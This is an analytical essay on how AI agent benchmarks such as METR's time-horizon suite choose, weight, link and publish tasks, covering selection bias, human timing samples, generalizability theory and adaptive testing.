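In *Against the METR graph*, written for Transformer, Nathan Witkin says he thinks METR's tasks are too contrived for the chart to mean much. METR's own paper lists ways the tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks limit resources or punish a single mistake. In the original study, no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the longer tasks, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result. His objection is mainly to the level of capability reported rather than the trend, since success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones.

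A suite also depends on the sample of people timed on its tasks. METR found these people mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. On problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintain that code were 5 to 18 times faster than these outsiders. Witkin argues that experts would save the most time on long tasks, so a better sample would narrow the range of task times and make progress look slower.

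Some of the evidence in the article supports the opposite conclusion. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Removing that overhead would make progress look faster, as with the time estimates for SWE-bench Verified.

Thomas Kwa of METR accepts that METR's practice of making tasks just beyond current models' abilities leaves room for selection bias. Suppose models A and B each pass half of all one-hour tasks, and B passes 40% of the tasks that A fails. A suite builder who has only A to test with discards every task A passes, so A scores 0% on the remaining tasks and B scores 40%. If B is newer, the suite shows progress even though the two models are equally good at one-hour tasks overall.

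This bias affects comparisons between the models that builders used to screen the tasks and later models. It should matter less in comparisons among models released after the screening. But when builders choose tasks they expect models to manage soon, they also favour work on which progress is fast, and that can affect the slope for longer.

Automatic scoring may add to the problem. Kwa points out that companies can train models on any task a program can grade, and that they do a lot of this training. To avoid overestimating performance on real work, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard. If this kind of training has become more common, newer models benefit from it more, and the trend is steeper on gradable tasks than on other work.

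The Harbor Index kept only 82 of over 6,000 candidate tasks from 54 benchmarks, after filtering for difficulty and removing broken tasks. In the 13 benchmarks with at least three surviving tasks, average success rates ranged from 2% to 24%. When Hardy and colleagues restricted their analysis to benchmarks with four or five surviving tasks, reliability and the models' share of the variance both fell. They suspect that the non-random selection is partly responsible. With nine models and so few tasks, that is only a guess, but tasks that nearly every model fails can do little to distinguish between models.

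### What the theory needs instead of random draws

In generalizability theory, tasks only have to be exchangeable, not drawn at random. Tasks are exchangeable if, apart from features the analysis already includes, nothing known about them beforehand gives a reason to expect one to behave differently from another.

Hardy and colleagues make this plausible by treating each benchmark's tasks as draws from that benchmark's own process of construction and grading. For METR, the universe would be the tasks that the same staff might have produced with the same budget and rules. The bootstrap then estimates how much the slope would vary between suites built that way. It gives no estimate for suites that another team would build, or for software work in general. Hardy and colleagues consider stating such limits part of good practice.

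This is a sound reply, but it gives up most of what readers want from the chart. It also requires the process to stay the same, and METR's did not. The tasks it added in January 2026 probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty. To look for such changes, evaluators can group tasks by who made them and when, then fit a separate trend to each group. If the slopes differ by more than the bootstrap predicts, the tasks are not exchangeable.

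Witkin also claims that nobody could calculate proper confidence intervals for the human times, because the sample of people is biased and the same people did several tasks. The overlap is not a serious obstacle, since an analyst can treat people as another facet with its own variance component. The bias is harder to deal with, because nobody can tell from METR's data how fast engineers outside its network would have been. One reader of the article suggested that critics write down their predictions for a different group of people and then get METR or someone else to test them.

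### Choosing the tasks

Before making any tasks, evaluators should define the universe of tasks by the kinds of work it covers, the range of times humans take to complete them and the ways of checking an answer. METR wrote that revising its suite had highlighted how important this is. Until then, it had described its principles for choosing tasks in several places, including a paper, a call for task submissions and a blog post.

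Some questions about capability can't be answered until their terms are defined. Kwa, for example, asks what a three-year time horizon would mean. It could mean that the model can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project alone. None of METR's tasks involve going back and forth with a person, so they can't be used to distinguish the two.

A definition makes something close to real sampling possible. A team interested in software maintenance could draw 300 requests at random from a company's records and try to turn each into a task. If it had to drop 200 because no program could score them, it could publish that number so readers would know that the trend covered about a third of the work. The team should not reject a task because a current model passes it. If the suite needs harder tasks, the team can draw ones that take people longer,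 because human time does not depend on any particular model's weaknesses.

The weights are part of the definition too. Nguyen and Fithian compare three schemes. Equal weight for every task suits a universe from which tasks are drawn one at a time, equal weight for every family suits a universe of families, and METR's square-root weights are a compromise. Take a suite with one family of 25 tasks and 25 unrelated tasks, and a model that passes 80% of the family and 40% of the rest. Its score is 60% with equal task weights, 42% with equal family weights and 47% with METR's. All three scores come from the same runs, so more runs would not settle which score is right.

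Evaluators can stratify a suite by dividing the universe of tasks into groups by human time and domain, then deciding in advance how many tasks to draw from each. This prevents gaps that even a random draw can leave, such as a suite with no long cybersecurity tasks. If each group has its proper share of the suite, differences between the groups no longer add to the sampling error. In the earlier example of ten models and 50 tasks, differences in the speed of progress between tasks contributed 0.020 to the slope's error variance. If half of that came from differences between domains, stratifying by domain would reduce the contribution to 0.010.

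Each domain needs both short and long tasks. METR's suite doesn't meet this requirement, because its single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds all come from the SWAA collection, while most of its tasks between a minute and several hours come from HCAST. As a model's horizon grows from seconds to minutes, the tasks near that horizon therefore change from SWAA to mostly HCAST, and any other difference between the collections would look like an effect of task length.

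A suite's mix of domains can greatly affect the level of the measured horizon. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes, whereas METR measured about 2 hours on software. If a suite combined both kinds of work, its horizon would depend heavily on how much of each it contained.

**New families or more variants.** Variants of an existing task are cheap, which makes them tempting, but they do not reduce the error that a whole family shares. If a new family has a set-up cost on top of the cost of each task, the best number of tasks per family is roughly

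√(set-up cost of a family / cost of a task × variance specific to each task / variance shared within a family)

The task-specific variance here includes random variation between runs. In the invented benchmark, with four runs per task and half of the interaction variance shared within families, the second ratio (task-specific to shared variance) is 1.5. If setting up a family costs four times as much as adding a task, the best number of tasks per family is about 2.4. For the same money, ten tasks per family would produce an error variance about 50% higher than two or three would. METR's 228 tasks in 79 families average 2.9 per family, which is close to the best number in this example, although its families differ in size.

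**Tasks for the oldest and newest models.** Measuring a trend requires tasks near the limit of each model's ability, so easy tasks are worth keeping after new models have mastered them. Epoch AI found that its study of acceleration was limited mainly by a shortage of benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of model releases. The easy tasks can be fairly crude, because small errors in the oldest models' time horizons hardly affect the slope. Kwa concedes that METR's shortest tasks are fairly crude.

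Gaps at the top do more harm to forecasts. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Weeks later, METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's 15-to-40-hour range fits inside that interval, so the measurement could not show whether the forecast had already come true.

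Builders also have to include tasks much longer than the best model's current horizon. If a suite's longest tasks are four times that horizon, the best model would reach them in about seven months at the doubling time of about 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues report.

### Linking a new suite to an old one

Suites that need longer tasks every few months will keep changing, and each change can break the trend. Test designers avoid this by linking the old and new versions. They keep some tasks in both, or give both to some of the same test-takers, and use the overlap to put the results on one scale.

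Suppose model A took only the old suite, model C took only the new one, and model B took both. The old suite gives the gap between A and B, the new suite gives the gap between B and C, and the two add up to the gap between A and C. Hardy and colleagues prove more generally that, under a simple additive statistical model, two models are comparable whenever a chain of shared conditions connects them. But the comparison is fragile if B is the only model that took both suites, because B may be unusually good at the new tasks.

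METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January 2026. The others were no longer available, would have needed major changes to their scaffolds, or had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR ran two of the 14, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks with its old software before their developer withdrew them. Reusing the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 was reasonable, because those models' horizons depend on tasks that take a few seconds, and METR kept all 66 of those tasks in the suite.

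The linking models should cover a wide range of ability, as METR's published results show. METR lists horizons on both suites for seven models, and the average change from the old suite to the new one is only about −4% on a logarithmic scale. A single correction factor based on that average would have treated the suites as nearly equivalent. But the horizons of all five newer models rose, while those of both GPT-4 versions fell. In a straight-line fit to the seven pairs of logarithmic horizons, one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.26 doublings on the new one. An evaluator who had retested only recent models would probably have missed most of this stretch in the scale.

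The seven models scatter around the line by about 0.37 of a doubling. A link based on one model would typically be off by about that much, while a link based on nine would be off by about 0.12 of a doubling if their errors were independent. The errors are partly shared, so using nine models would reduce the error by less than this.

Shared tasks can serve as a link only if they stay the same. Clarifying a task's instructions or repairing its scoring program may improve the task, but the changed version counts as a new task for linking. Evaluators should also drop a shared task from the link if its difficulty suddenly falls compared with the others, since its answer may have leaked.

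When evaluation software changes, its effect on scores should be measured separately from the effect of changing tasks. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both its old and new software and compared the scores task by task, which removes the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software. GPT-4o's horizon was 35% shorter with the new software and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 34% longer, so no single adjustment could correct both, though the second difference could easily be chance.

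Open-weight models make good links because anyone can download and keep them. It would also help to run other models on a reserve of unpublished tasks before companies withdraw those models.

### Spreading tasks over more benchmarks

Rankings from different agent benchmarks often disagree. In Hardy and colleagues' data, the model rankings on CORE-Bench Hard and τ-bench Airline are fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.58. Between AssistantBench and SWE-bench Verified Mini the correlation is −0.40, so those two benchmarks rank most pairs of models in opposite orders.

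Someone who wants to know which models are better at agent work in general should spread the tasks across several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that using all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75, with the same total number of tasks.

Their variance shares explain most of the gain. With 100 tasks from one benchmark, the error is about 4.1% of the total variance, compared with 3.2% for differences between models. Of that error, 3.1 points come from models that do unusually well on one benchmark, either in general or with a particular scaffold. Spreading the tasks over nine benchmarks divides those 3.1 points by nine, which cuts the total error to about 1.4% and gives a reliability of about 0.70, close to the published projection. Most of the remaining error comes from models that suit a particular scaffold, and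 neither more tasks nor more benchmarks will reduce it.

| Design | Estimated cost | Projected reliability |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks on the nine benchmarks | Over $47,000 | Highest of the three |
| Balanced selection of tasks | About $19,000 | Similar to the full set |
| About 14 tasks per benchmark | $8,144 | About 0.71 |

The cheapest design costs 83% less than the full set, but its reliability target is lower. At comparable reliability, the saving is about 60%. The target of 0.71 means the variance between models is 2.5 times the error variance. Hardy and colleagues took that standard from detection limits in laboratory measurement, and they do not claim it is the right threshold for AI benchmarks.

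The gain from breadth also depends on the added benchmarks being about as informative as the existing ones, enough models taking all of them, and setup costing nothing extra. The first condition does not quite hold even among these nine benchmarks. Without CORE-Bench Hard, the projected ratio of signal to error falls short of the range Hardy and colleagues use as their standard. The costs cover only running existing tasks, so a team like METR, which has to make new tasks and time people on them, would save much less.

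How evaluators combine the results also matters. Hardy and colleagues compared two rankings of models with results on four outside benchmarks. One ranking used simple average scores, and the other used ability estimates that allow for differences between tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds. The average rank correlation was 0.46 for the simple average and 0.79 for the adjusted estimates, which corresponds to ordering about 73% and 89% of model pairs correctly. The adjusted ranking did better on all four benchmarks, but each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences was statistically clear.

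All of this concerns rankings at one point in time. For a trend, the argument for breadth depends on how much the speed of progress differs between kinds of work. A suite drawn from one domain could give the wrong slope for AI progress in general, however many tasks it has. But if the aim is to measure progress in software, adding web browsing and customer service tasks would only obscure it.

### Letting each model's results choose its tasks

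Adaptive testing, which some school and professional exams use, skips tasks that are far too easy or too hard for the test-taker. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models.

The method first uses the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question. To test a new model, it asks one question and estimates the model's ability from the answer. It then picks the unused question that would add the most information. A question's information is its discrimination squared times P(1 − P), where P is the model's estimated chance of success. After each answer, the method updates its ability estimate and picks again, so the questions get harder if the model keeps succeeding and easier if it keeps failing.

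Hofmann and colleagues tested this method on saved copies of six models from different stages of training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the method used one-fiftieth as many questions as random selection and gave steadier and more valid results.

| Average over the benchmarks | Random selection, 10 questions | Adaptive, 10 questions | Random selection, 500 questions | Adaptive, 500 questions |
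|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting rank on a similar benchmark (places) | 20.0 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation between successive copies (lower is better) | 29.0 | 10.7 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

The program can also stop once the estimate is precise enough. For one model, that took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through. The program also avoided faulty questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. In a test of 100 MMLU questions, adaptive selection included 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

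These were short questions, and the savings for agent suites would be different. Adaptive selection saves runs, but it needs a large pool of finished tasks, and human timings are a major expense for very long tasks. It also needs results from many models to estimate task difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues had results from 102 models, while Nguyen and Fithian had 26 for METR's suite. Adaptive selection might be more promising for choosing which tasks to rerun when linking two suites.

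Adaptive selection has a serious drawback for measuring trends: old and new models attempt different tasks, so task difficulty no longer cancels out, and any error in the estimated difficulties of the hard tasks biases the slope. Suppose older models did badly on certain tasks because they were poor at using tools, and newer models have overcome that weakness. The recorded difficulties are now too high, so the ability of a new model that passes these tasks will be overestimated. If ability really rose by six doublings in two years and the hard tasks' difficulties are one doubling too high, the measured rise will be seven doublings, and the doubling time will appear to be 3.4 months instead of four.

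Hofmann and colleagues describe a related problem with the hardest questions. Questions that none of the original models could answer all get the same maximum difficulty, because the results give no basis for ranking them. A model better than any of the originals quickly reaches these questions, and the program can no longer measure its ability finely. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly updating the difficulties with new results.

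An evaluator who uses adaptive selection for a trend should also give every model a fixed core of tasks that covers the whole range of difficulty. Whenever the task difficulties change, the evaluator should recalculate every model's ability, including those of older models. A second trend fitted to the core alone would show whether the changing selection had affected the slope.

Adaptive selection is also subject to the reliability-validity paradox. Choosing tasks with high discrimination removes faulty tasks, but also sound ones that need an unusual skill, because success on them is only weakly related to general ability.

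### What to publish

Others need the material in this table to work out how much the choice of tasks matters, because a doubling time with one confidence interval is not enough.

| Publish | So that others can calculate |
|---|---|
| The result of every run, labelled by task, family, model, scaffold and date | How much error comes from tasks, families and runs |
| The weights and the analysis code | Whether other weights change the slope |
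| The rule for choosing tasks, and how many candidates failed it and why | How much of the intended work the suite leaves out |
| Every person's time on every task, including failures, with guesses marked | How much errors in the human times matter |
| Results on both versions of a suite for retested models | The linking error |
| Every model's horizon in each bootstrap resample | The slope's error for any period or set of models |

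METR already provides much of this. It publishes its analysis code and raw data, and the public data made Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis possible. Individual human times are useful partly because a task's estimated time depends on how they are averaged. According to Kwa, an arithmetic mean would make the task times about 25% longer than METR's geometric mean does. If that difference is the same at every task length, it changes only the level of the trend, and others can use the individual times to check whether it is the same.

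Publishing the horizons from each resample would take little extra work, since the bootstrap already produces them. The slope's error depends on how correlated the models' errors are, which separate intervals for each model do not show. A table with one row per resample and one column per model would let anyone fit a line to each row and see how much the slope varies. Each resample has to use the same draw of tasks for every model, and the evaluator should state that it does.

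The published interval should also come in two versions, one that keeps the list of models fixed and one that resamples the models as well.

Evaluators can do all of this without publishing the tasks. They can publish code numbers for the tasks and families instead, which is enough for the calculations and keeps the answers out of future models' training data.
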